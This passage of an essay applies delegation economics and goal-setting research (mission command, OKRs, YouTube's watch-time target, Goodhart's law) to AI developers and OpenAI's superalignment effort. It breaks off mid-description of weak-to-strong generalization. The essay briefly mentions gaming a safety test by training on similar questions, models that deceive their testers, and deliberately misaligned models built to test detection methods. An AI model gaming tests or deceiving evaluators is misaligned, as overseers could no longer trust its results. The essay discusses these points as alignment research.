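Some American officers argue that the U.S. Army should push decisions as far down the chain of command as possible. Trent Lythgoe, an Army officer and instructor, calls this "hyper-decentralized command" in the Joint Force Quarterly article *Beyond Auftragstaktik* (2020) and considers it dangerous. He argues that its supporters overlook the planning behind German improvisation. General Heinz Guderian's corps planned and rehearsed extensively before crossing the Meuse in May 1940. One of his division commanders then pushed ahead overnight without orders. The move was within Guderian's intent, but it left the division exposed, and Guderian had to rush tanks across the river to save it from a French counterattack.

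Lythgoe's other main example is Israel. In the 1956 Suez Crisis, Israeli brigades fought almost independently, with little more than mission orders and a commander's intent. They often failed to support one another, and some soldiers killed others on their own side. Israel then gave higher commanders more control over coordination and won decisively in 1967. This suggests that the added control helped, but much else had changed, and Israel opened the 1967 war with a surprise attack that destroyed most of Egypt's air force.

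Israel's 2006 war in Lebanon is harder still to interpret. According to Siboni's *Command in the IDF* (2007), numerous committees examined the failings it exposed in the Israel Defense Forces (IDF). Critics also attacked the army's 2006 doctrine, and *The IDF* (2017) presents the simplicity and clarity of a later version partly as a response to them. But *The Israel defense forces in the Second Lebanon War* (2008) also blames other things, including two that a clearer intent would not have remedied: a late recognition that it was a war, and years of policing duties that had eroded fighting standards.

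Lythgoe argues more generally that shared understanding, which the Army itself calls perishable, decays as events diverge from what everyone expected when they agreed on the intent. Lythgoe therefore proposes a repeating cycle. The commander issues the intent with only the control needed for coordination, subordinates act on their own initiative and report back, and the commander uses their reports to coordinate again.

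Defenders of mission command can reply that they already do something close to this. Under the Army's 2019 doctrine, commanders should keep adjusting their level of control, whereas Lythgoe cites a manual from 2016. Lythgoe also agrees that many commanders control too much, and that war's uncertainty makes some decentralization necessary. There is a sharper disagreement over whether intent alone can coordinate forces. The Marine Corps Association's *Simple Orders in Complex Warfare* argues that a simple, unified intent can coordinate many scattered forces, and that this matters most when communications are poor. It cites Field Marshal Slim's defeat of the Japanese 15th Army in the Second World War.

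Poor communications would also interrupt the reports that Lythgoe's cycle depends on, so subordinates would have to rely on the intent for longest when nobody could update it. Kluck was in that position in September 1914. According to the fourth part of *The Reverse Side of Auftragstaktik*, Moltke had no personal contact with his army commanders between 2 August and 11 September.

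## When delegating a decision beats directing it

Unlike Moltke, Kluck could see the French army in front of him, but he also had different aims. A principal, who has the right to decide, can either hand a decision to an agent who knows more but has somewhat different aims, or keep the decision and make it with less information. Economists call this choice the delegation problem. Bengt Holmström posed it in 1977, and economists have since worked out how far the principal's and agent's aims can differ before delegation stops being worthwhile.

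### One decision and a difference in aims

Suppose the colonel has to settle how long a company should hold a river crossing during a ten-hour day. The right time, θ, is a number between 0 (leave at once) and 1 (stay all ten hours), and it depends on things only the captain can see from the riverbank. The time the company actually stays is y. The colonel wants y to equal θ. The captain likes a fight and would rather stay until θ + b, so b is the difference in their aims.

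In the standard version of the problem, every value of θ is equally likely and both sides know b. The colonel's loss is (y − θ)², so doubling the error quadruples the loss. The captain's loss is (y − θ − b)².

A captain who decides freely always stays b longer than the colonel wants, so the colonel's loss is b². If the colonel has to decide without any information, the best order is five hours, the middle of the range. The average loss is then the variance of θ, which is 1/12, or about 0.083. Free delegation is therefore better as long as b is below about 0.289, or almost three hours. If the captain wants one extra hour (b = 0.1), the loss from delegation is 0.010, far less than from the uninformed order. If the captain wants three extra hours (b = 0.3), the loss is 0.090, which is slightly more.

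Whether delegating beats directing depends on the size of b relative to the colonel's uncertainty. If the range of possible times were twice as wide, the colonel could tolerate twice the difference in aims.

### Deciding on the agent's report

The colonel could also ask the captain for a report and then decide, but a captain who wants an extra hour has a reason to exaggerate, and the colonel knows it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that once each side allows for the other's behaviour, the captain reveals only which of several intervals θ lies in. The colonel can believe this vague report because the captain could exaggerate only by jumping to the next interval, and the colonel would then order a stay too long even for the captain.

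When b = 0.1, the most informative report possible is whether the right time is above or below three hours. The colonel then orders the midpoint of the reported interval, either one and a half hours or six and a half. A captain who sees that the right time is exactly three hours would like to stay four, which is equally far from both orders, so the captain gains nothing by lying. The colonel's average loss is (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12, or about 0.031. This is much lower than the loss from deciding without a report, but about three times the loss from letting the captain decide.

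Each interval has to be 4b longer than the one below it, so fewer intervals fit as b grows. Krishna and Morgan (2004) point out in *Contracting for Information under Imperfect Commitment* that the captain can't credibly reveal anything once b reaches 1/4. At b = 0.3, the colonel's loss is therefore 0.083, the same as with no information.

With N intervals, the loss from a report is 1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3. With two or more intervals, the second term alone is at least b², the loss from free delegation. So in this standard case, free delegation beats a direct report whenever the report contains any information. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, found more generally that delegation is better unless the difference in aims is large relative to the principal's uncertainty.

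A neutral go-between can improve on a direct report. *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation* (Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues, 2009) derives the smallest loss a mediator can achieve by filtering the captain's report and adding noise, which weakens the reward for exaggerating. That loss is b(1 − b)/3. At b = 0.1 it is 0.030, barely better than with a direct report, but at b = 0.3 it is 0.070, lower than under either free delegation or an uninformed order.

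### A ceiling on the agent's choice

The colonel can do better still by letting the captain decide within a limit. Because the captain is always biased towards staying too long, the limit should be a latest departure time. The best limit is 1 − b, so at b = 0.3 the captain may leave at any time up to hour seven.

For any θ up to 1 − 2b, the captain's preferred time is below the ceiling and the company stays b too long, as before. For higher values the captain stops at the ceiling, and the error is then somewhere between b too long and b too short. Averaging over the whole range gives

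(1 − 2b)b² + 2b³/3 = b² − 4b³/3

At b = 0.3 the loss is 0.054. The ceiling is at 1 − b because that is the average θ in the cases where the captain would reach it. So when the captain stays as long as the order allows, the company leaves at the time the colonel would have chosen knowing only that the captain wanted to stay at least that long.

| Colonel's average loss | b = 0.1 | b = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
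| Captain decides freely | 0.010 | 0.090 |
| Captain decides, up to a ceiling of 1 − b | 0.009 | 0.054 |
| Colonel decides on a mediated report | 0.030 | 0.070 |
| Colonel decides on a direct report | 0.031 | 0.083 |
| Colonel decides without information | 0.083 | 0.083 |

Delegation under a ceiling beats an uninformed order for every b below 1/2. When b reaches 1/2, the ceiling has fallen to five hours, so the captain always hits it and has no discretion left. Goltsman and colleagues proved that no other binding rule does better in the standard case, even one that picks actions partly at random. Under other assumptions, a single range of permitted actions isn't always best, but Alonso and Matouschek (2008) show in *Optimal delegation* that it is best when the two sides' aims are close enough.

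In this setting, a better-understood or more widely accepted intent makes b smaller, and a constraint limits the loss from the remaining difference. The ceiling reduces the loss by 4b³/3, which is about 0.001 at b = 0.1 and 0.036 at b = 0.3, so constraints matter little between people who nearly agree. Improving agreement, where possible, helps more. Halving b from 0.3 to 0.15 would cut the loss from free delegation to 0.023, less than half the loss that remains if b stays at 0.3 and a ceiling is added.

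The colonel also needs much less information to set a ceiling than to give a detailed order. Setting a ceiling requires a rough idea of how the captain's aims differ from the colonel's, but no knowledge of what is happening at the river.

The colonel could also pay the captain to align their interests. Krishna and Morgan show that full alignment is possible but never the best policy. In the standard case the necessary payment averages b, so removing a difference of 0.1 would cost 0.100, ten times the loss from leaving it in place. The best contract pays for only partial alignment and still includes a ceiling.

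Delegation has this advantage only if the colonel lets the captain's decision stand. The captain's choice reveals θ, so the colonel will always be tempted to subtract an hour. A captain who expects that will add an hour beforehand, which turns the decision back into a report, with the larger loss that reports bring. Dessein found that even keeping a veto usually leaves the principal worse off than full delegation, unless the difference in aims is extreme.

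### Decisions that have to fit together

With two companies at the river, each captain's choice also has to fit the other's. Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek (2008), in *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?*, study this problem in a firm with two divisions. Each division loses profit when its decision doesn't suit local conditions and when the two decisions differ. A number δ gives the importance of matching relative to local fit. Each manager puts a weight λ, between 1/2 and 1, on their own division's profit and 1 − λ on the other's. Either the managers talk to each other and then decide separately, or both report to headquarters, which decides for them.

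If λ is below 17/28, or about 0.61, letting managers decide separately is better than having headquarters decide, however much matching matters. As δ rises, managers expect headquarters to impose a compromise, so they exaggerate their local needs more and headquarters learns less. Managers who decide for themselves have less reason to exaggerate as δ rises, because each has more reason to listen to the other. General Motors worked somewhat like this in the 1920s. Its president, Alfred Sloan, set up a committee where engineers from different divisions could exchange ideas, while the division managers kept their authority.

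The result changes when managers care only about their own division (λ = 1). If matching is a tenth as important as local fit, the formulas of Alonso and colleagues give a combined loss of 0.158 for separate decisions and 0.166 for central ones, as a share of the variance in local conditions. If the two are equally important, the losses are 0.50 and 0.46. Central decisions have the lower loss once matching is more than about a fifth as important as local fit (δ ≈ 0.2).

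*Governing Adaptation* (Rantakari, 2008) also finds that the gap between central and separate decisions doesn't grow steadily with the need for coordination. *Organizing to Adapt and Compete* (Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek, 2015) shows that a centralized firm can sometimes adapt to local conditions better than a decentralized one, even when local managers know more than headquarters and have almost no conflict of interest.

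### Formal and real authority

So far the captain has known θ without having to find it out. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997), both sides have to work to learn which option is best. Formal authority is the right to decide, and real authority is effective control over the decision. A superior who has learned nothing will usually approve whatever an informed subordinate proposes, because choosing alone could easily be worse. The subordinate then has real authority without formal authority.

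Giving the subordinate the formal right as well encourages initiative, because nobody can then overrule the option he or she finds. But the subordinate's favourite option is sometimes not the superior's. Suppose the superior finds the best option half the time, and the subordinate's favourite is worth 90 percent as much to the superior. The subordinate finds that favourite half the time under supervision, but three-quarters of the time when free to decide. Keeping authority then gives the superior 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.9, or about 0.73 of the best possible result. Delegating gives 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5, or 0.80. If the subordinate's favourite were worth only 60 percent as much, keeping authority would be better, at 0.65 against about 0.58.

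Real authority can also pass to subordinates without anyone deciding that it should. Aghion and Tirole list several causes, including superiors with too much to oversee, decisions too urgent to investigate, and oversight split among several superiors who must all agree before they can intervene. A subordinate whose aims differ a lot from the superior's may also withhold information that would make the superior more likely to overrule them. An intermediate arrangement lets the subordinate go ahead without approval, while the superior can still stop the work but only with effort. The superior will then intervene only when a lot is at stake.

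More freedom doesn't necessarily lead an agent to learn the right things. In Deimen and Szalay (2017), an expert chooses what to investigate. An expert who also has the power to decide learns only which decision they personally prefer. An expert who has to persuade someone else may gather information useful to both, and in those cases asking for advice beats delegation, contrary to the standard result. Ball and Gao (2024) show that a constraint can also encourage learning. When information is costly, it can help to forbid a range of decisions around the one an uninformed agent would choose, because this makes staying uninformed less attractive.

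### What fails for rival AI developers

AI developers fit the model best in that they know more about their own systems than governments or other labs do. But they too may not know θ, which here is how quickly it is safe to proceed. An agent as ignorant as the principal would choose 1/2 + b, with an average loss of 1/12 + b², so delegation would add the loss from the agent's bias, b², and bring no benefit.

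Enforcement is the clearest failure. If an agent can ignore the ceiling, the loss goes back to b². Alonso and Matouschek (2007), in *Relational delegation*, find that the best arrangement depends on how far the principal can commit to its own rules, and no principal has authority over all the labs to make such a commitment. Governments can enforce limits, but only within their own borders. Without a commander, nobody can make the decision centrally either. The labs as a group have free delegation by default, so a limit is worth having if it works better than no limit, even if it works less well than central control would.

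Nobody knows b for these developers, and it probably changes with what their rivals do. A ceiling can still help despite a moderate error about how far the aims differ, but not despite an error about the direction. Suppose the colonel sets a nine-hour ceiling, thinking that b is 0.1, when it is really 0.3. The loss is 0.063, still well below the 0.083 of an uninformed order. If b is really 0.5, the loss is 0.142, and the colonel would have done better to give an uninformed order. A ceiling can also be too tight. At seven hours, with a true b of 0.1, the loss is 0.015, which is worse than having no ceiling. And if the captain wants to leave three hours early, a ceiling has no effect. For AI developers, the direction may be easier to judge than the size, since competition gives them a reason to move faster.

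Competing labs are also likely to be close to λ = 1, and a lab that gains from a rival's failure would fall outside the scale. Given the two-division results, this is a reason to settle in advance the few choices that have to match, such as what every lab would treat as a signal to stop. Each lab can make the other choices itself, including most research directions.

The most serious problem is the assumption that too much and too little do equal harm. Suppose staying too long is a hundred times as harmful as leaving too early by the same amount, because the enemy would capture the whole company. A colonel with no information would now order a stay of about 55 minutes, with an average loss of 0.275. Free delegation at b = 0.1 used to have an eighth of the loss of an uninformed order, but its loss is now 1.0, almost four times as large. The largest difference in aims at which free delegation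 still beats an uninformed order falls from 0.289 to 0.052. Adjusting the ceiling doesn't help either. The best ceiling is also about 55 minutes, and the captain would always choose to stay longer than that, so the ceiling leaves no discretion.

People disagree about which error is worse in AI, since delay also does harm, for example by making medical treatments arrive later. But releasing a system that no one can recall or control could do permanent harm, and the model's averages are less useful when one bad outcome ends the series of decisions. On this reasoning, developers could keep wide discretion over choices they can reverse, but choices that could do irreversible harm would need limits that leave little or no discretion, even among developers whose aims are close.

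## Turning a purpose into targets: goal-setting theory, OKRs and north-star metrics

The standard delegation problem leaves out effort, so its captain may choose badly but never slacks. Managers worry a good deal about effort, and many respond by setting a target. A target can also provide the measure that a statement of purpose lacks, but people may start working toward the target even when it no longer serves the purpose.

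### What specific, difficult goals do

The psychologists Edwin Locke and Gary Latham built goal-setting theory on hundreds of studies. In many of them, experimenters give one group a specific, difficult goal, such as solving 20 anagrams in ten minutes, and ask another group to do its best. The first group usually does better. Locke and Latham's 2002 review, *Building a Practically Useful Theory of Goal Setting and Task Motivation*, reports a difference of 0.42 to 0.80 standard deviations across several meta-analyses. This means the average person with a specific goal outperforms about 66 to 79 percent of those who were doing their best. Locke and Latham attribute the difference to the fact that "do your best" lets each person decide what is good enough.

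In goal-setting theory, a goal affects performance in four ways. It directs attention towards relevant activities and away from others, increases effort, makes people persist for longer, and leads them to use what they know or look for new strategies. Only the last helps much when people don't know how to reach the goal.

The size of the effect depends on people's commitment to the goal, especially when it is hard, on their ability to reach it, and on feedback about how they are doing. Locke and Latham have claimed that performance rises in a straight line with difficulty as long as people are committed, can reach the goal and have no conflicting goals. Many organizations do not meet that last condition, including most of those that would have to share a goal for AI.

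The effect of goals also depends on the complexity of the task. In a 1987 meta-analysis, Robert Wood, Anthony Mento and Locke found an effect of 0.76 standard deviations on easy tasks, such as reacting quickly, but only 0.42 on complex ones, such as scientific and engineering work. *A meta-analysis of the goal-setting/performance literature* found considerable variation between studies even after correcting for sampling error and unreliable measurement, so an average effect is a poor guide to any particular case.

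### When nobody knows the method

A performance goal specifies a result, such as getting 60 trucks across the river by four o'clock, while a learning goal specifies something to find out, such as three workable ways to get them across. In *Learning versus performance goals*, Seijts and Latham (2005) argue that a performance goal can make people do worse when they mainly need new knowledge or skills rather than more effort, and recommend a specific, challenging learning goal instead.

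Dawn Winters and Latham tested this in 1996 by asking students to draw up class schedules. Students with a performance goal did best on a simple version of the task, while those with a learning goal did best on a complex version. In an earlier air traffic control simulation, a performance goal had also interfered with learning. This is probably because beginners need most of their attention to understand the task, and a target takes some of it away.

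These learning goals were as specific and difficult as the performance goals, so the results don't support setting vague goals. The results also come from tasks that experimenters knew people could do. Researchers working on a new problem may look for three methods when none exist, and nobody knows whether a learning goal helps as much in that case.

### From Drucker to Doerr

The management writer Peter Drucker proposed "management by objectives and self-control" in *The Practice of Management* (1954). Managers would help set their own objectives, derive them from the company's, and use measurements to direct their own work. Andy Grove adapted the idea at the chip maker Intel. According to O'Reilly's *Introduction to OKRs*, he asked two questions: where do I want to go, and how will I know I'm getting there? The answer to the first is an objective and the answers to the second are key results,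 which give OKRs their name. John Doerr learned the system at Intel in the 1970s and introduced it in 1999 to Google, where he was an investor. It later spread to companies including LinkedIn, Spotify and General Electric.

Google's *Set goals with OKRs* recommends ambitious objectives with key results that are easy to grade from 0 to 1. Everyone in the company can see everyone else's OKRs. A team should usually score between 0.6 and 0.7, because a team that always scores 1 is aiming too low.

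Suppose a team at a video site sets the objective of helping new users find something worth watching. At the end of the quarter, it grades three key results by how far each has moved from its starting point to its target:

| Key result | Start | Target | Reached | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New users who return within a week | 20% | 30% | 27% | 0.7 |
| Typical time to find a first video | 60 seconds | 30 seconds | 45 seconds | 0.5 |
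| Interviews with users who left | 0 | 40 | 36 | 0.9 |

The average is 0.7, which Google would consider about right. But a team that scored 1, 1 and 0.1 would have the same average, and the result it neglected might be the one another team was waiting for.

Shishir Mehrotra, who ran product and engineering at YouTube, saw this happen. In Masters of Scale's *Why your company needs new rituals*, he describes teams that broke promises to help other teams but were satisfied because they had still achieved 70 percent of their goals. YouTube's quarterly system scored ambitious targets and promises to colleagues the same way, though the two need different scoring. His essay in Coda's *Rituals for hypergrowth* explains how YouTube replaced that system with two cycles. The company chose its larger priorities every six months, and every six weeks teams made a short list of commitments that they expected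 to meet in full, so that others could rely on them.

Google also says that OKRs are not employee evaluations. This separation is meant to stop people from choosing easy targets, but it is hard to maintain. Fortune (2019) reported that YouTube used its corporate metrics in deciding how to pay staff.

There is much less evidence on OKRs than on goals in general. Butler, Zimmermann and Bird (2023), in *Objectives and Key Results in Software Teams*, interviewed 47 people at a large software company and then surveyed a group of more than 4,000 engineers. They found that middle managers seemed critical to turning lofty goals into work people could do. They recommend better data, more transparency and a structured introduction of OKRs. The study had no comparison group, so it shows where OKRs cause difficulty but not whether the company would have done worse without them. Laboratory results on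 specific goals don't settle that either, because OKRs also involve public scores, quarterly deadlines and deliberately unreachable targets.

### YouTube's billion hours

A north-star metric is a single number used to represent a lasting aim. YouTube's aim was to give viewers something they valued. Until 2012 it measured this mostly by video views, so its recommendation system optimized for clicks. A viewer looking for a recent fight might click on a picture of a punch, find a man in his living room talking about the fight, and then try another video with much the same result. In Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* (2015), the engineering director Cristos Goodrow recalls that the system counted each of these disappointing views as a success.

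On 15 March 2012, YouTube began ranking videos by how long people watched. Daily views fell by about 20 percent. One creator phoned to complain that he had quit his job to make the kind of video the change had just demoted. In a post that year, *Why We Focus on Watch Time*, YouTube said that longer viewing was a sign of happier viewers and created more opportunities to earn revenue.

That autumn, YouTube's leaders set a goal of a billion hours of watch time a day by the end of 2016, as Efrati reported in *YouTube Revenue Lags Forecasts as Competition Mounts*. Watch time was then about 100 million hours a day, so it would have to grow by about 78 percent a year. Mehrotra justified the number by comparing it with television, which people watched for about 5.5 billion hours a day. Susan Wojcicki, who became chief executive in 2014, later said the goal "gave our tech people a North Star".

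Mehrotra had to persuade teams outside search and recommendations that the goal concerned them too. He told the networking team that a billion hours would mean about twice the traffic of the whole internet at the time, so they would have to rethink how YouTube streamed video. Other teams added autoplay, built a home page for each user's interests and worked more closely with creators. The recommendation team used AI to choose what people would see next. Corby-Tuech's *OKR's, YouTube and the Danger of Unintended Consequences* reports that the company-wide objective had key results for particular teams. The goal was fixed, but teams could choose how to pursue it. The approach succeeded by its own measure, as YouTube reached a billion hours in October 2016.

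The engineers had less discretion over the purpose. At a 2017 conference, someone asked Paul Covington, who had helped design the recommendation system, how engineers decided what it should aim for. He replied that another division chose: "Product tells us that we want to increase this metric". In military terms, the engineers had a task and a measure, but asking whether the measure still served the intent was someone else's job.

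That question became urgent as conspiracy theories and disturbing children's videos spread. A Bloomberg investigation, published in the Daily Herald as *YouTube executives ignored warnings, letting toxic videos run rampant*, drew on accounts from more than 20 current and recent employees. Before leaving Google in 2016, privacy engineer Yonatan Zunger proposed that YouTube keep videos that nearly broke its rules but stop recommending them. YouTube rejected the idea, then adopted it in January 2019. A former senior manager told Bloomberg that staff had been too absorbed in hitting their goals to pay attention to anything else.

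YouTube disputes that it put engagement above everything else, and says it began adding measures of responsibility to its recommendations in late 2016. Many of Bloomberg's sources were anonymous, and some had left the company unhappy. YouTube also has evidence that the metric did not reward harmful videos. It reported in a 2021 post, *On YouTube's recommendation system*, that watch time rose by 0.5 percent over two and a half months when it demoted salacious and tabloid-style videos. If so, the company could have acted sooner without missing its target, though neglecting the problem would not have lowered anyone's score either.

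The same post cites independent research that found recommendations weren't steering people towards extreme content. But research on the system after YouTube changed it in 2019 can't show how it behaved while the company was working towards a billion hours. The recommendations still had a wide reach. Brookings' *Echo chambers, rabbit holes, and ideological bias* attributes about 70 percent of YouTube's views to them.

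YouTube now asks some viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and counts time as "valued" only if they give four or five. A model predicts the ratings other viewers would have given. This measure is closer to the aim, but YouTube points out that a viewer may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat. So it also has human evaluators judge whether videos are misleading or harmful, and demotes those that come close to breaking its rules, even if viewers like them. In the terms used for the colonel's order, YouTube has added a constraint, because no version of the metric covered everything it cared about. Beaupré, a YouTube director, describes the objective as long-term value to users and says no single metric is a good indicator of it (PPC Land, *Subscribers skip 90% of uploads in their feed, YouTube director says*).

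### Goodhart's law

Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone relies on it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its familiar form: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure.

A small model shows one way this happens. Let V be how much viewers value a video, compared with the average, and let E be everything else that affects its score. The score is M = V + E. If V and E are independent and normally distributed, with an average of zero, then among videos with a score of m the average value is

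m × var(V) / [var(V) + var(E)]

Suppose V and E have equal variance. A video that scores ten points above average is then worth five points more than average to viewers. Using the score to reward creators can make it a worse measure of value, because some creators may notice what is rewarded and learn to inflate their scores with misleading pictures. If that doubles the standard deviation of E, its variance quadruples, and the same ten-point lead indicates only two points of extra value.

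In this model, a higher score still indicates a slightly higher V. It can indicate a lower V when the things that raise E also reduce V, as when a creator keeps viewers waiting for a payoff that never comes. Before 2012, watch time may have been a fair sign of satisfaction across ordinary viewing, but a system that searches billions of videos for the longest viewing sessions will pick out the cases where people watch for a long time without being satisfied, such as someone who stays up late watching and regrets it.

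Replacing views with watch time was still an improvement because it removed the reward for the most obvious trick. Goodhart's law is a reason to expect that any replacement will need replacing too. Even so, measurement can be useful. YouTube discovered the problem with views by studying other data.

### The "Goals Gone Wild" dispute

*Goals Gone Wild* (Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2009) argues that such failures are a systematic side effect of goal setting. It compares goals to a prescription drug that managers have been handing out over the counter. At Sears in the early 1990s, a sales quota of $147 an hour led auto repair staff to overcharge customers and do unnecessary work. Employees of the disk drive maker Miniscribe shipped bricks to meet their shipping targets. Ford wanted a car that would weigh under 2,000 pounds, cost under $2,000 and be on sale in 1970. It met those goals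 with the Pinto, whose fuel tank could catch fire in a rear-end collision.

They also cite experiments. Students asked to correct either the grammar or the content of a brochure were less likely to fix both kinds of error than students asked to do their best. People choosing stocks sacrificed quality when they had difficult goals for both quantity and quality. In a 2004 experiment by Ordóñez, Schweitzer and a third researcher, people with a specific, challenging goal were more likely to overstate their results, especially if they had narrowly missed it.

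Locke and Latham replied with *Has Goal Setting Gone Wild, or Have Its Attackers Abandoned Good Scholarship?* According to CBS News, they accused their critics of relying too much on anecdotes and of generally poor scholarship. Locke and Latham accepted the cheating result but asked whether it was typical. Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues (2009) agreed in their rejoinder, *On Good Scholarship, Goal Setting, and Scholars Gone Wild*, that it wasn't. They said this supported their argument, because most goal-setting experiments give people a simple task with one measured outcome and no chance to cheat, and so could hardly have found the harm.

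That is a good answer to the claim that side effects are rare, but it doesn't show that they are common. The rejoinder compares goal setting to Vioxx, an arthritis drug that passed its trials but that its maker withdrew after evidence linked it to heart attacks. The comparison is persuasive partly because many readers already know that Vioxx turned out to be harmful. Latham and Locke (2009) replied again in *Science and Ethics*, which discusses what should count as evidence against goal setting.

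Other research casts doubt on some of the cases in *Goals Gone Wild*. The legal scholar Gary Schwartz argued in 1991 that Ford's notorious calculation of the cost of burn deaths was written for regulators and concerned rollover fires in American cars generally, not lawsuits over the Pinto. *Goals Gone Wild* attributes the shortage of New York taxis on rainy days to drivers going home once they reach a daily earnings target. Henry Farber tested this with records of many taxi trips and reported in 2015 that drivers generally worked more when they could earn more, and that rain didn't raise their hourly earnings.

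The evidence on cheating has held up better. David Welsh and Ordóñez found in 2014 that people given consecutive high performance goals were more likely to behave unethically. They attributed this to exhausted self-control, a theory that later replications have put in doubt.

Both sides could accept most of the checks that *Goals Gone Wild* recommends to managers in its warning label: whether a goal leaves out something essential, whether its time horizon is right, and whether a learning goal would suit a changing environment better. They disagree about how much protection such checks provide. Locke and Latham recommend control systems and firing people who cheat. Those measures might have caught the bricks at Miniscribe, but they would not have applied to YouTube's engineers, who broke no rule by increasing watch time.

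### Purpose without a number

Andrew Carton's 2018 study of NASA, *"I'm Not Mopping the Floors, I'm Putting a Man on the Moon"*, suggests that an organization would find it hard to avoid these problems with numbers by relying on its purpose alone. Carton used archives from the 1960s to find out how employees came to connect their daily work with the agency's highest aims. An aim such as advancing science was inspiring but too distant to relate to wiring a circuit. President Kennedy narrowed NASA's several aims to one, then focused attention on a concrete objective, landing on the Moon. The Mercury, Gemini and Apollo programmes gave employees steps towards it that they could connect with their own jobs.

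Carton studied one famous success, which also had an enormous budget. *A (Blurry) Vision of the Future* (2014), by Carton, Chad Murphy and Jonathan Clark, provides better comparative evidence from 151 hospitals and an experiment with 62 groups of employees. Groups did best when leaders used vivid images of the future and named only a few values, but leaders tended to offer abstract visions and long lists of values. An image helps because people are more likely to picture the same thing, whereas each person can read something different into a word like "excellence", as Bungay's fictional team did with "world-class".

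In *Corporate Purpose and Financial Performance* (2019), Claudine Gartenberg, Andrea Prat and George Serafeim used survey answers from about half a million employees to look for a link between sense of purpose and company profits. A strong sense of purpose alone had no clear relationship with a company's later results. Companies did better when employees also said that management was clear about where the company was going and how to get there. The relationship came mainly from the answers of middle managers and professional staff, the group that Butler and colleagues found so important to OKRs. The study can't rule out that well-run companies tend to have both clear managers and good results.

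### How specific a fixed goal should be

The Moon landing and the billion hours were both specific goals, but in different ways. Anyone could picture a person standing on the Moon and tell whether it had happened, and nobody could fake it by improving a statistic. Kennedy's goal also left the method open. NASA decided in 1962, more than a year after he proposed the landing to Congress, to use a small craft that would separate in lunar orbit and land. The billion-hour goal set an exact amount of viewing but didn't describe what viewers would gain from it.

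When the route is unknown, the lasting goal should describe the end state concretely enough that two teams using different methods would recognize the same success. It should also help them choose when two good things conflict. A number belongs in the lasting goal only if it would be very hard to reach without achieving the purpose. The number of trucks across the river passes that test fairly well, but watch time doesn't.

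Numerical targets are more useful for lower-level goals, over periods short enough that someone can replace the targets before people learn to exploit them. YouTube reviewed its teams' commitments every six weeks but kept the metric above them for more than four years. Reviewers also have to check whether the metric still tracks the purpose, and their pay should not depend on the answer.

Much of the work on making advanced AI safe is at the stage where learning goals work better than performance goals. "Score 95 percent on this safety test" is a performance goal, and a developer could reach it by training a model on questions like those in the test. A learning goal such as "Find two independent ways to detect whether a model is deceiving its testers, and report how each one fails" is also demanding and checkable, but it leaves researchers free to choose the method, and other labs would still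 learn something from a failure.

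## Deadline goals in alignment research and the superalignment pledge

Kennedy's goal for NASA also had a deadline. On 25 May 1961 he asked Congress to commit the country to "landing a man on the Moon and returning him safely to the Earth" before the decade was out. By then the United States had put one astronaut in space, for about 15 minutes. In July 2023 OpenAI promised to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years, but it disbanded the team responsible after ten months.

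### What Apollo's deadline had behind it

NASA's engineers argued for more than a year about how to reach the Moon. One enormous rocket could carry a craft to the surface and back, or smaller rockets could launch parts for the crew to assemble in Earth orbit. The engineer John Houbolt pressed for a third method, lunar orbit rendezvous, in which a small lander would leave the main craft in orbit around the Moon and return to dock with it. This would save a lot of weight because the fuel for the trip home could stay in lunar orbit. But a failed docking would strand the astronauts beyond rescue, and nobody had yet docked two spacecraft. NASA chose Houbolt's method in July 1962. Astronauts first docked two spacecraft in March 1966, and two astronauts landed on the Moon on 20 July 1969.

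Leaving the method open helped because the engineers learned which method was best only after Kennedy had set the goal. But it would have helped little without a verifiable goal, advice that the goal was feasible, and steady funding. Even the Soviet Union, which had every reason to expose a fake, could verify the landing. Before committing himself, Kennedy had asked for advice on feasibility, and the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun had told him that the country had an excellent chance of getting a crew to the Moon first. Congress then paid about $25 billion through a single agency, NASA. The agency received more than 4 percent of federal spending at its peak in 1966, and it kept its funding when its engineers changed their plans.

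A research goal with a deadline needs much the same support. Outsiders must be able to recognize success, and someone should have reason to think the deadline is feasible. The funder has to keep paying while researchers change their approach.

### The superalignment pledge

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a new team led by Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, head of alignment. At the time, developers aligned their models mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training reinforces the ones they prefer. This method depends on people telling good answers from bad ones. OpenAI expected that people would no longer be able to do so for systems much smarter than humans, and thought such systems could arrive within the decade.

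The team planned to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher, an AI system that does alignment research. OpenAI would then use vast amounts of computing power to scale up this system's work and align more capable systems step by step. The plan works only if people can trust the first automated researcher. AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview, describes the aim as a "trustworthy" human-level researcher that would help solve the rest of the problem.

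OpenAI proposed several ways to earn that trust. AI systems would help people evaluate work that was too hard for them to judge alone. The team would automate the search for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble inside the model. It would also deliberately train some misaligned models to test whether its methods caught them.

OpenAI set a deadline of July 2027 for its superalignment goal, which it called incredibly ambitious. It admitted that it might fail and expected its research priorities to change substantially. The company dedicated "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the effort. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) reported that Leike called this "not a small amount".

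### Weak models teaching strong ones

The team published its best-known result in December 2023, in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023). Nobody could test how humans would supervise a superhuman model, because none existed. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* instead studied an analogy in which a small model takes the human's place and supervises a much larger one.

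They first trained a small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, making mistakes along the way. They then trained a large model on those flawed labels. For comparison, they also trained the large model on correct answers, which gave a ceiling for what it could do. Their measure is the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (large model taught by small − small model) / (large model taught correctly − small model)

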